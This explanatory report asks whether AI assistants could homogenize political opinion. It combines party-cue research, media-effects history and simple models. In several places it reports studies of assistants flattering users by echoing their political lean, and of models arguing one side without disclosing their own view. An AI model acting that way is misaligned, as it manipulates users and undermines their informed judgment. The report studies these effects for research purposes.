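# Could AI Assistants Become Dominant Sources of Political Cues and Make Public Opinion More Alike?

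## What is an opinion cue, and what would count as homogenization?

An opinion cue is a signal of where a source stands on an issue, which a person can adopt without weighing the arguments. Parties, newspapers, unions and churches have long given such cues to voters, who face more questions than they have time to study. AI assistants now answer political questions too. In this report, the term means general-purpose public chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A few companies run the most widely used assistants, so if many people took political cues from these assistants, opinions across the population might grow more alike.

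California's 2026 ballot carried 14 propositions, and Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) described voters using chatbots to sort through them. Suppose two of these voters ask the same assistant how to vote on a water storage bond that neither has heard of. One is a progressive who tends to like public works, and the other is a conservative who dislikes state borrowing. If both get the same answer and give it some weight, their views end up a little closer together. But the assistant may infer their politics and recommend "yes" to the progressive and "no" to the conservative, in which case their views may end up no closer, or further apart.

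Voters often state their politics when they ask an assistant for voting advice. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asks Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, and gets a recommendation to back the incumbent mayor. A libertarian Republican in Atlanta asks ChatGPT which candidate for governor is the most libertarian, and gets a name. Both had already decided what they valued and wanted a candidate to match, which is different from taking the assistant's view on trust.

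### Cues and arguments

A cue influences people only through its source, whereas an argument gives reasons or evidence for a position and can persuade no matter who states it. One way to tell them apart is to keep the text the same and change the name on it. Any influence that disappears with the name came from the cue. Political scientists often treat cues as inputs to a heuristic, which *How Voters Form Left-Right Images of Parties* defines as a rule that turns weighted pieces of information into a judgment with less effort than the alternatives. Tappin and McKay (2026) point out in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the weight people give to party cues varies dramatically with the context.

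An assistant's reply usually mixes argument and cue. In the same article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted from the New York Times, David Rand, a Cornell researcher who studies AI persuasion, says the models persuade by supplying factual claims and explaining things clearly, which is influence by argument. A Los Angeles psychotherapist quoted there, who had used ChatGPT to pick candidates, gives another reason: "I actually respect its intelligence, I guess." That is closer to following a cue. The same chatbot text could persuade one reader through its arguments and serve as a cue for another.

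The cue can also be hard to spot. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six language models 220 contested questions, first forcing each model to pick a side and then posing as a user who leaned one way and wanted help with the same question. Of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's lean, 85% did not say that the model had a view of its own. Such a reply looks like pure argument, though the choice of arguments may follow the model's position. Pradhan and colleagues tested models, whereas Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, uses "assistant" for the whole product, including the standing instructions and filters that a company adds to the model. Any of these can change a political answer.

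### Three changes that look alike

Writers on AI use "homogenization" broadly. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) applies it to language, perspective and reasoning. Here it means only a fall in the spread of opinions across people or between groups. If people all started writing in the same style but disagreed about taxes as much as before, that would not count as homogenization.

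The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly how far a typical person's opinion is from the average. Researchers also measure effects in SDs so that they can compare studies that use different scales. For example, a 5-point move on a scale with an SD of 25 is a move of 0.2 SDs. The partisan gap is the difference between the average opinions of opposing parties' supporters.

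Suppose two parties are the same size, and their supporters rate a policy from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favor). The table compares three possible changes with the starting point.

| | Party averages | Average of everyone | Partisan gap | SD inside each party | SD of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 and 60 | 50 | 20 | 15 | 18.0 |
| Everyone moves up 5 points | 45 and 65 | 55 | 20 | 15 | 18.0 |
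| Everyone moves a tenth of the way to 50 | 41 and 59 | 50 | 18 | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| The parties draw closer but stay as varied inside | 45 and 55 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 15.8 |

Moving everyone up 5 points is an average shift, meaning a change in the population's mean opinion. It could decide a referendum, but any two people would still disagree as much as before. Moving everyone toward 50 leaves the mean unchanged and brings opinions closer together, both within and between the parties. In the last row, the gap between the parties halves, but supporters of the same party differ from each other as much as before.

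The SD of everyone falls in both of the last two rows because it depends on both the spread inside the parties and the gap between them. With two parties of equal size, its square equals the square of the SD inside the parties plus the square of half the gap (at the start, 225 + 100 = 325). Either part can shrink alone. If the members of each party moved closer to their own party's average, so that the SD inside each party dropped from 15 to 10, the SD of everyone would fall to 14.1, lower than anywhere in the table. The parties would still be 20 points apart, and few people would say the country had come to agree. A fall in overall spread and a fall in the partisan gap both count as homogenization, but a study that reports only one doesn't show whether the other occurred.

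### A simple model of following a source

The simplest way to describe someone who partly follows a source is as a weighted average. A person starts with opinion x, consults an assistant whose answer amounts to position a, and gives that answer weight w, a number between 0 and 1. The person ends at

(1 − w)x + wa.

With w = 0 the answer has no effect, and with w = 1 the person adopts it outright. If everyone gets the same answer, the term wa adds the same amount to every opinion, so it doesn't change the distance between any two people. The term (1 − w)x multiplies every such distance by 1 − w, and does the same to the SD and the partisan gap.

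Now let the answer depend on who is asking, which is what tailoring means here. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user, is one cause of it. Write the answer as a = c + sx, where c is the part that every user gets and s is how far the answer moves when the user's own opinion moves by one point. Putting this into the formula gives

[1 − w(1 − s)]x + wc,

and the SD changes by the factor 1 − w(1 − s).

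To illustrate with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, suppose the conservative California voter is at −5 and the progressive one is at +5 on a scale from −10 to +10, with w = 0.1 and c = 2.

| s | Answers to the two voters | Where the voters end | Distance between them | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same answer) | +2 and +2 | −4.3 and +4.7 | 9.0 | falls 10% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and +4.5 | −4.55 and +4.95 | 9.5 | falls 5% |
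| 1 | −3 and +7 | −4.8 and +5.2 | 10.0 | none |
| 1.2 | −4 and +8 | −4.9 and +5.3 | 10.2 | rises 2% |

In every row, the average of the two voters moves from 0 to +0.2, so a poll that tracked only the average could not show whether opinions were growing more alike or further apart.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related model to study AI that rewrites or explains the posts people send one another. In that model, the AI pulls each expressed opinion toward a "neutral point", the one opinion it leaves unchanged. In the notation above, that point is c/(1 − s), as long as s is below 1. Partial tailoring weakens the pull but moves the neutral point further from zero, from +2 when everyone gets the same answer to +4 when s = 0.5.

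Pradhan and colleagues come near to measuring c and s directly. They pose each question once with the user leaning one way and once with the user leaning the other, and score both replies from −4 to +4. The mean of the two scores shows how far the model's own side comes through, much as c does. Half the difference shows how far the reply follows the user, much as s does, although the strength of the user's lean has no score of its own. On public policy, three of the six models mostly followed the user and one, Grok 4.6, leaned toward its own side. The other two gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies. (What audits, studies that put set questions to an assistant and score the answers, find across many assistants is a larger subject, taken up later.)

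Replies without a verdict are hard to fit into the model. A voter who takes an even-handed summary as a sign that the question is close has effectively received a = 0 and moves toward the middle. Another voter may take no signal from the same summary, which makes w zero.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) note in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* that decades of experiments on advice-taking support the averaging, since people usually revise their first judgment only part of the way. In their forecasting game, which had 69 participants, people who saw two AI recommendations kept roughly a third of the weight on their initial guess. But these were numerical forecasts about city services, which have a right answer. People may be much less willing to revise an opinion on abortion, so the weight in that game is a poor guide to w in politics. The model also has no term for certainty, so a voter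 who keeps the same position but loses their doubts counts as unchanged. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, warned in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that users may "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

### What a homogenizing source would need

For a source to dominate and to homogenize, the model requires wide reach, real weight in people's judgment, and similar answers to different people.

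Reach is the share of a population that receives an assistant's political content in a given period. The 10% fall in the table assumes that everybody asks. If the assistant's position matched the average opinion and a random half of the population asked it, the SD of the whole population would fall by about 5%, or by about 1% if only a random tenth asked. Liu and Sinchaisri distinguish the chance that someone consults an AI from the weight they give its advice. Both matter here, because an assistant would have little effect if many people used it but gave its political answers little weight, or if people trusted it highly but hardly anyone asked it about politics.

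Identical answers can push parties apart if some groups give them more weight than others do. In the earlier example, the parties average 40 and 60. If an assistant tells everyone 70, and supporters of the party at 60 give this a weight of 0.2 while the others ignore it, the gap grows from 20 points to 22. The SD of everyone still falls by about 3%, because opinions within the trusting party move closer together.

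Under the third condition, answers can vary a good deal and still homogenize opinion, as long as the variation is unrelated to the user's own opinion. If the answers scattered at random around the average opinion, as widely as the population itself, the SD at w = 0.1 would still fall by 9.4%. Answers undo homogenization when they line up with the views people already hold. That can happen even if users never state their party. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that swapping one side's contested terms for the other's, without changing the substance of the question, reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. It could also happen without any tailoring, if conservatives and progressives chose different assistants with different leanings.

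The two rival predictions about assistants are mostly predictions about s. On the convergence view, assistants give nearly everyone the same account of an issue, and opinions move toward it. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expects this because models "behave basically the same way for everyone" until a user supplies context. He thinks convergence may be a good thing, though sycophancy gives him some doubts. On the reinforcement view, assistants repeat each user's own opinion, and differences persist or grow. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues for this view on the basis that training rewards agreement with the user.

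Evidence of sycophancy alone does not establish the reinforcement view. An assistant whose answers move halfway toward each user's opinion (s = 0.5) still narrows the spread of opinions, though half as fast as one that ignores users' views. Differences persist in full only if the answers shift one-for-one with users' opinions, and they grow only if the answers shift by more than that.

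## When do people follow a trusted source instead of weighing the arguments?

How much weight people give a source, the w in the model above, depends on the issue, the source and what else they know. Nearly all the evidence is about cues from parties, politicians and interest groups. These cues can clearly change opinions, but researchers disagree about why. Some think cues are useful information for people with little time, while others think people follow their party's cues out of loyalty. This disagreement matters here because an assistant can supply information as well as a party can, but people don't belong to it as they do to a party.

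### Cues as shortcuts

In 1988, Californians voted on five competing initiatives to reform car insurance. None of them clearly belonged to either main party, and insurers channeled some of their campaign money through groups that looked pro-consumer. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used an exit poll to compare voters who could answer questions about the content of the initiatives with voters who could not. Badly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position differed from well-informed voters by less than 3 percentage points on every initiative. Badly informed voters who did not know that position differed by 8 to 49 points.

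Lupia's knowledge score gave credit for some blank answers. Stricter scoring of the same data puts the differences at 3 to 8 points for voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who did not, so the pattern is weaker but still present. An exit poll also cannot show that the cue caused the votes, since people who knew where the insurers stood may have followed the campaign more closely in general. Still, the case shows that a cue can be useful even when it comes from an opponent. A driver who thought that insurers wanted higher premiums could treat their support for an initiative as a strong reason to vote against it.

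Samuel Popkin made a broader case for shortcuts in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991). According to adambrown.info's summary, *Popkin*, voters start from what they know about a candidate as a person and judge how likely such a person is to make a good president.

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins worked out when it makes sense to believe a source. In their model, which Lupia (2004) sets out in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a voter has to accept or reject an option, and a speaker, who may be lying, calls it better or worse than the alternative. The voter starts with three beliefs: the probability b that the option is better, the probability c that the speaker wants what the voter wants, and the probability k that the speaker knows the truth. Informed speakers tell the truth if they share the voter's interests and lie if their interests are opposed, so the voter has reason to believe the speaker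 only if c is above one half and k is above zero.

Even then, a firm prior opinion can outweigh the advice. Suppose the speaker certainly knows the truth and calls the option better. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is better becomes

bc / [bc + (1 − b)(1 − c)].

With c = 0.8, a voter who starts undecided (b = 0.5) moves to 0.8 and follows the advice. A voter who starts at b = 0.1 moves only to 0.31 and still rejects the option if the two possible mistakes are equally bad. So even a well-trusted source should have the most influence on issues where people have not made up their minds.

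In this model, influence depends on what the voter believes about the speaker, so a voter with false beliefs about the speaker follows bad advice. Lupia also describes a telephone experiment with 1,464 people. Interviewers told four-fifths of them that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on more prisons. The rest heard about no host. All then gave their own opinion. The interviewers also asked how much the host knew about the issue and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia concludes that a source has influence when people see it as knowledgeable and trustworthy, and that a shared ideology matters because it affects these perceptions. If so, an AI assistant could become a source of cues without belonging to any political side, as long as its users believed that it knew the subject and shared their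 goals.

People may be worse at using shortcuts than the theory suggests. *Political expertise, ecological rationality and party cues* compares state legislators with an online sample of the public on a task with clear standards for a correct judgment. The legislators were much more accurate on average than even the most attentive members of the public. There was also some evidence that adding party cues with no useful information made both groups less accurate.

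### Cues as loyalty

The best-known evidence for party loyalty comes from experiments on welfare policy. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave students a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than most real programs, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, plus food stamps, day care and college tuition. The other paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of 18 months. The report also stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse.

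In the first study, liberals gave the plan an average of 5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7 when Democrats supported it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives gave it 5.49 when Republicans supported it and 2.69 when they opposed it. Whether the plan was generous or harsh had no direct effect on either group's ratings. In two further studies, Cohen added groups who read about the plans with no mention of parties, and told the other groups that each party had taken a position contrary to its usual one.

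| Average rating (1 to 7) | Generous plan, no party named | Harsh plan, no party named | Generous plan, Republicans in favor | Harsh plan, Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.75 | 3.31 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives | 3.00 | 4.71 | 5.00 | 3.57 |

When no party was named, liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one. Swapping the party labels reversed these preferences but left the two camps about as far apart. Liberals rated the generous plan 1.75 points higher than conservatives did when no party was named, and 1.80 points lower when the labels were swapped. This comparison is rough because the liberals and conservatives in the table took part in separate studies with slightly different plans.

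These reports also quoted politicians, so some of the influence might have come from their arguments. Cohen therefore ran another study in which 29 liberals read about the generous plan, either with no mention of parties or with only the percentages showing that Democrats opposed it. The average rating was 5.20 without the percentages and 4.07 with them, so the party cue lowered ratings even without politicians' arguments.

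Conservatives who saw the party labels said they had read the report as closely as those who didn't, and remembered about as many details (9.8 against 10.1), so the students were not simply saving effort. Cohen's explanation is that a party's position changes what people think a policy is. A Republican who hears that Republicans support a job training program may think of it as teaching skills instead of giving money away. The evidence for this is mixed. The labels did not change the balance of positive and negative thoughts that the conservatives listed, though a fourth study found changes in the facts people assumed about the policy and in the values they saw in it. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* describes another version of the identity account, in which people find it distressing to disagree with a group they feel attached to, and adopt its position to avoid that distress.

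Students in the first study also denied that their party had influenced them. When asked what had contributed to their opinion, they rated the details of the proposal at 5.71 out of 7 and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at 3.25. If people are equally unaware of an assistant's influence, researchers cannot measure that influence by asking them about it.

Cohen's effects are very large, at more than 2 SDs, but they are a poor guide to the general public. Cohen chose students with strong partisan views, among whom loyalty should matter most and the SD is small. The samples were also small, ranging from 28 to 79 people according to Bullock's *Online Appendix to “Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate”* (2011).

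Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope studied a broader sample in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. Republicans followed his cue whether it was liberal or conservative. The most willing to follow were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and, oddly, people who called themselves conservatives. In *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023), Barber and Pope found that people who cared a great deal about an issue resisted a liberal cue from Trump but followed a conservative one more readily than others did.

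These experiments all give people a cue they might never have seen otherwise. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) instead studies real campaigns, using panel surveys, in which the same people are interviewed several times. When an issue becomes prominent in a campaign, as the future of Social Security did in the American election of 2000, opinions on it often become better predictors of the vote. Voters might be switching to the candidate who agrees with them, or adopting the views of the candidate they already prefer. Because the panels recorded people's opinions before the issue became prominent, Lenz could check whether votes or opinions had changed, and he mostly found voters adopting their candidate's view. Panel data cannot rule out every other cause, but these results suggest that people also follow cues outside experiments.

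Party cues in ordinary news may be much weaker than those in researchers' materials. Skytte (2025), in *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, tested party cues in real news coverage, where they are often subtle and come with more information about the policy. Most people's policy views barely changed.

### When a shared source unites people and when it divides them

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account of how messages from politicians, journalists and experts spread through a whole public. Zaller's model has three steps, which give it the name "receive-accept-sample":

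- **Receive.** People who pay close attention to politics take in more of the messages.
- **Accept.** People reject a message that conflicts with their values, but only if they notice the conflict, often by recognizing which side the message comes from. Attentive people usually notice. Inattentive people accept most of what reaches them.
- **Sample.** When someone asks for their opinion, people answer from whatever considerations come to mind at that moment. Few have a settled view to report.

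To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each supporter of party A has three reasons in mind for a policy and one against, and each supporter of party B has one for and three against. If each person answers based on one of their reasons, picked at random, 75% of A's supporters and 25% of B's will favor the policy. Ten new messages then appear. Inattentive people receive two of them and attentive people receive eight.

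| | Party A in favor | Party B in favor | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any messages | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| Leaders agree: inattentive people | 83% | 50% | 33 |
| Leaders agree: attentive people | 92% | 75% | 17 |
| Leaders disagree: inattentive people | 67% | 33% | 33 |
| Leaders disagree: attentive people | 88% | 13% | 75 |

When leaders agree, all ten messages favor the policy, and no one has reason to reject them because of their source. An attentive supporter of party B adds eight reasons for the policy to the one they already had, which makes nine for and three against. The more attention people pay, the closer the two parties' supporters come to agreeing.

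When leaders disagree, the same amount of attention that earlier brought the two parties' supporters together drives them apart. Party A sends five messages for the policy, and party B sends five against it. An attentive supporter of party B receives four of each, discards the favorable ones because they come from the other side, and ends up with one reason for the policy and seven against. Inattentive people receive one message from each side and accept both, which draws them toward the middle.

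Zaller's main historical example is the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to support it if they paid more attention to politics. By 1970 the leaders had split, and attentive liberals had turned against the war while attentive conservatives still tended to support it. A similar pattern appears in other debates, according to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*. When party leaders openly disagree about a policy, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to differ more than those with less education.

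An assistant that gave everyone similar answers could have the same effect as leaders who agree, even while the parties were quarreling, as long as nothing prompted people to resist the answers. A reputation for neutrality would make resistance less likely. If supporters of one party came to see the assistant as favoring the other side, the attentive ones would start to reject its answers, and the gap between the two parties' supporters could widen. Assistants may also weaken the link between how closely people follow politics and whether political messages reach them. Someone who ignores political news all year can still ask a chatbot about the ballot the night before voting, and on Zaller's account such people are the least likely to resist the answer.

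The distance between party leaders also affects how people respond to arguments. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, ran two experiments, one on oil drilling and one on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Participants read arguments for and against, and the researchers varied the strength of each side's argument. Some participants heard nothing about the parties. Others learned which party was on which side and were told that the parties were either far apart or close together. Without party labels, or when the parties were close together, people tended to side with the stronger argument. When the parties were far apart, people followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

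### Whether cues crowd out arguments

If loyalty distorts judgment, a cue from a party leader should make people less open to arguments for the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence, far more than earlier studies had used. The more than 5,000 American participants were all Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. On each of five issues, they saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither, and then gave their own opinion.

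This design can distinguish two ways of responding to a cue and an argument. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the leader's cue alone moves people 0.6 points toward the leader's position, and the argument alone moves them 0.3 points away from it. People who treat the two as separate pieces of information would move 0.3 points toward the leader's position after seeing both, while people who ignore the argument once they know that position would move 0.6 points.

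Tappin and colleagues found that the leader's cue often moved people more than the message did, but the message moved them about as far whether or not they had seen the cue. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes some Trump voters who read that, according to a Senate report, techniques such as waterboarding rarely produce reliable intelligence. They shifted toward that view by a similar amount whether or not they knew that Trump supported waterboarding. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the main results.

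Tappin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that party cues work because they contain useful information. The data are strong evidence against the idea that loyalty keeps people from responding to arguments. But loyalty could still have some influence, since a person could move toward a leader out of attachment and toward an argument on its merits. MIT Sloan also notes that the leaders' positions came without the justifications and talking points that partisan media would normally supply.

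Other experiments had similar results. In 2011, Bullock had people read news-style articles that described a policy in much more detail than earlier studies had, and he varied the policy and the parties' positions separately. The details of the policy affected opinions at least as much as the party cues did, and the cues did not stop people from thinking about the policy. *Party Cues Don't Blind Voters* reports a similar result for ballot initiatives. People often moved away from their party's position when they read strong reasons to. *How interest groups influence public opinion* finds that, with interest groups, arguments matter more than the source. It adds that several earlier studies had found cue effects for such groups without separating the group's name from its argument.

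The results of Druckman and colleagues on polarized parties are one exception. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports another, in which corrections of vaccine misinformation made people see vaccines as less harmful only if the correction came from someone in their own party. Vaccines had by then become a partisan issue, and accepting a claim about safety requires trusting whoever makes it. The study by Tappin and colleagues is still the best guide to the typical case because it covers so many issues. The effects of cues and arguments usually add together, but on some charged subjects, whether people consider an argument at all depends on its source.

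A cue can also change opinions without any argument, even when it comes from a politician whom few people know well. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position‐Taking on Voter Attitudes*, ran field experiments with state legislators. Constituents first answered a survey, and some then received a letter in which their own legislator took a position they opposed. In one of the two studies, some letters described the legislator's view only very briefly, while others explained it in detail. The letters moved opinions toward the legislator's position with or without a full justification, and people did not think less of legislators for disagreeing with them. According to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler expected even larger effects for prominent figures such as a president. Because constituents received real letters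 from their own representatives, the result is harder to attribute to an artificial survey setting.

People seem to rely on party cues because they lack information about a policy, and thinking harder doesn't supply it. Tappin and McKay ran two large experiments with American adults, which the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) summarizes. Some participants got factual details about a policy, and others had to put more mental effort into their answers. Only the policy details measurably weakened the influence of party cues, and the size of the effect varied by issue. If people followed cues to save effort, thinking harder should have weakened that influence too. The result fits Cohen's finding that party loyalists had read the report closely. Tappin and McKay caution that some people may use policy details as a clue to what their own group would favor, which would be another form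 of cue-following.

People can follow their party because they lack one specific fact. In an experiment described in an LSE blog post (2019), Democrats were willing to favor either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on their party's position, until they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor. Warnings about cues have had less consistent results. In a study described in a University at Buffalo post, a message about the risks of relying on party labels made people less sure that they could infer a policy's content from its backers, but it reduced partisan bias only in some cases.

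Assistants usually explain what a policy would do, so their answers could weaken the influence of party cues while also providing cues of their own. If a voter learns from a chatbot who would pay for a bond measure, the party's endorsement may matter less. Where party cues keep the parties' supporters divided, their opinions could then move closer together even if the assistant takes no side.

### When cues should matter most, and what an assistant lacks

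People are most likely to follow a cue when the issue is unfamiliar, they trust the source, and no rival cue favors the other side. The evidence on familiarity is the most consistent. In the study from the LSE post, party cues had less influence on a policy whose ideological meaning was obvious. Cohen similarly argues that a party can do little to redefine the moral meaning of abortion or capital punishment, because people have already settled it for themselves. An assistant should likewise have much more influence on opinions about an obscure ballot measure than on opinions about abortion.

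Trust depends on a source's motives as well as its knowledge. In three survey experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party significantly less when told that it had adopted a position because of lobbying by interest groups or campaign donors. So even loyal supporters care whether a source acts in their interests, as Lupia and McCubbins's model implies. Users might react the same way if they learned that an assistant's answers on AI regulation matched the commercial interests of the company that built it.

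There is less evidence on rival cues, because most experiments give people only one source at a time. Zaller's model implies that when sources compete, attentive people follow their own side, while inattentive people are influenced by both. The additive effects that Tappin and colleagues found also suggest that opposing influences partly cancel. A voter who has already seen a party's voting guide should therefore be swayed less by an assistant than one who has seen nothing. On a long ballot, many voters will have seen nothing about some measures.

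The analogy between parties and AI assistants is limited mainly because party cues draw much of their strength from a shared identity. Cohen argues that people follow their group's judgment because they expect its members to share their values, and that a group has little influence on matters where it is irrelevant. An assistant is not a group, and its users don't think of themselves as fellow members. There is therefore no reason to expect an assistant to have effects as large as those Cohen found, or to be able to reverse someone's view of welfare just by naming a side.

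Sources can also influence people who don't identify with them. People who like a party without identifying with it sometimes adopt its positions. Insurers gave Californians useful cues in 1988 even though no one was loyal to them. *How interest groups influence public opinion* notes that some researchers think certain interest groups persuade "precisely because they lack reputations" and their political motives are unclear. An assistant with no obvious politics might be persuasive for the same reason.

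The lack of a shared identity also changes the direction of the influence. When a party endorses a policy, its supporters tend to move toward the policy and its opponents away from it, so a strong party cue can widen the partisan gap. An assistant that both sides trusted a little would influence each person less than a party cue does, but it would move supporters of both parties toward the same position.

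## Did earlier mass media make opinions more alike?

In the 1970s nearly every American home had a television, and most of the evening audience watched one of three national networks. If sharing a source makes people's opinions more alike, Americans' opinions should have become more alike then. George Gerbner, a communications researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that they did, but the evidence for this is weak. Studies of British newspapers give much better evidence that a shared source can change votes and opinions, but they measured averages, not how much people's views varied.

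### Television and the mainstream

Gerbner's cultivation research examines the influence of television as a whole. Most earlier studies had tested whether individual messages or genres changed people's attitudes, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*. Gerbner's team instead recorded what recurred across programs, such as violence, and then used surveys to check whether heavy viewers saw the world as more dangerous than light viewers did.

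In *Violence Profile No. 11*, Gerbner, Gross and colleagues (1980) added the claim that heavy television viewing makes the views of different groups more alike, which they called "mainstreaming". To test it, they sorted people by a characteristic such as income and compared light and heavy viewers within each group. Suppose 60% of poor light viewers and 30% of rich light viewers call crime a serious personal worry, while among heavy viewers the figures are 60% and 50%. The gap between rich and poor is 30 points among light viewers and 10 among heavy viewers. The real data on fear of crime followed roughly this pattern. In later work on politics, Gerbner's team reported that liberals and conservatives disagreed less on several issues if they watched a lot of television, mostly because the heavy-viewing liberals held more conservative views.

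However, these people chose how much television to watch. Rich people who watch for five hours a day are more likely than other rich people to be retired, out of work or less educated, and may share poorer people's worries for those reasons. The gap between rich and poor would then be narrower among heavy viewers even if television had no influence.

The sociologist Paul Hirsch reanalyzed the same national survey data in 1980 and found that most of the relationships disappeared after he controlled for several characteristics at once. He also found that people who never watched television were often more fearful and alienated than light viewers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Gerbner's team replied that nonviewers were a small and unusual group.

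Hirsch also objected to the theory's logic. Alongside mainstreaming, Gerbner's team had proposed "resonance", in which television affects people most when it matches their own lives, as violent programs might for residents of dangerous neighborhoods. Resonance can widen the gap between groups, and a theory is very hard to refute if both narrower and wider gaps count as confirmation. A test of whether assistants make opinions more alike should therefore state in advance which gaps are expected to narrow.

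Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, put the average correlation between viewing and television-like beliefs at about 0.1, which means viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in those beliefs. But an average correlation doesn't measure mainstreaming, in which heavy viewing makes different groups' beliefs more alike. If heavy viewing raised the score of a group that started low by 10 points and lowered the score of an equally large group that started high by 10, the average correlation could be zero even though the groups had become more alike.

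### Who received the news

Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, gave a different account of the network era in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007). The networks all showed the news in the early evening, so people looking for entertainment often watched it for lack of an alternative. These viewers learned something about politics and became more likely to vote. Because many of them had only weak ties to a party, their votes made elections less partisan.

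Cable television and then the internet gave these viewers other things to watch. In Prior's surveys, preferring entertainment to news made little difference to political knowledge among people with few channels, but among people with cable or internet access, those who preferred entertainment knew less and voted less. Many moderates stopped voting while strong partisans continued, so the electorate became more polarized even though few people had changed their minds. A study of assistants that looked only at voters could mistake a change in turnout for a change in opinion, since a tool that brought uninterested moderates to the polls would make the electorate look more united.

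In one respect, AI assistants are more like cable than like the networks, because they mostly discuss politics with people who bring it up. Television viewers in 1970 got the news without asking for it, so the networks reached even people who would otherwise have avoided it. Such people may never ask an assistant about politics, so assistants may do less than some writers hope to undo the fragmentation that followed the network era.

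### A newspaper that changed sides

On the second day of the 1997 British election campaign, The Sun, the country's best-selling newspaper, endorsed Tony Blair's Labour Party on its front page. The paper had strongly supported the Conservatives until then, and its owner, Rupert Murdoch, reportedly ordered the change. The Daily Star, the Independent and the Financial Times, three smaller papers that had not backed Labour in 1992, also endorsed the party.

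Readers tend to pick a newspaper they agree with, so a match between a paper's politics and its readers' votes is weak evidence that the paper influenced them. A better test is what happens when a paper suddenly switches sides. *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media* (Ladd and Lenz, 2009) used a survey in which the same people were interviewed four times between 1992 and 1996 and again after the 1997 election, so readers could be identified by the paper they read before it switched.

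Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among the 211 readers of the four papers, and from 32.2% to 43.0% among 1,382 other voters, so readers moved 8.6 points further toward Labour. After adjusting for earlier votes, party loyalties, class and many other characteristics, Ladd and Lenz estimated this difference at between 9.6 and 14.0 points. For the 102 people who had named one of these papers in every interview before the switch, the adjusted estimates ranged from 13.4 to 25.7 points, but they are imprecise because the group is small.

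Three checks support the view that the papers caused the change:

- **Timing.** The extra movement toward Labour appeared only between the 1996 and 1997 interviews, so the papers do not seem to have been following their readers.
- **Former readers.** Another 120 people had read one of the papers earlier but stopped before 1996. They were slightly less likely than other voters to move to Labour.
- **Similar voters.** In 1996, when the survey asked how people would vote, readers and closely matched non-readers differed by only about 2 points.

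Although the effect on readers of the four papers is large, they made up only about 13% of the voters in the survey, so a shift of 8.6 to 14.0 points among them would add between 1 and 2 points to Labour's national share. An AI assistant that had the same influence on each user but reached four times as many voters would have four times the national effect.

The switch also made readers more alike in one sense. In 1992 they split evenly between the two main parties, at 39% each, and by 1997 a clear majority voted Labour, although Labour's share also rose more than half as much among other voters. Readers also became less like other voters, as the gap in Labour's share between them grew from about 7 points to about 15. A source that reaches only part of the public can therefore make its audience more alike while widening the differences between that audience and everyone else.

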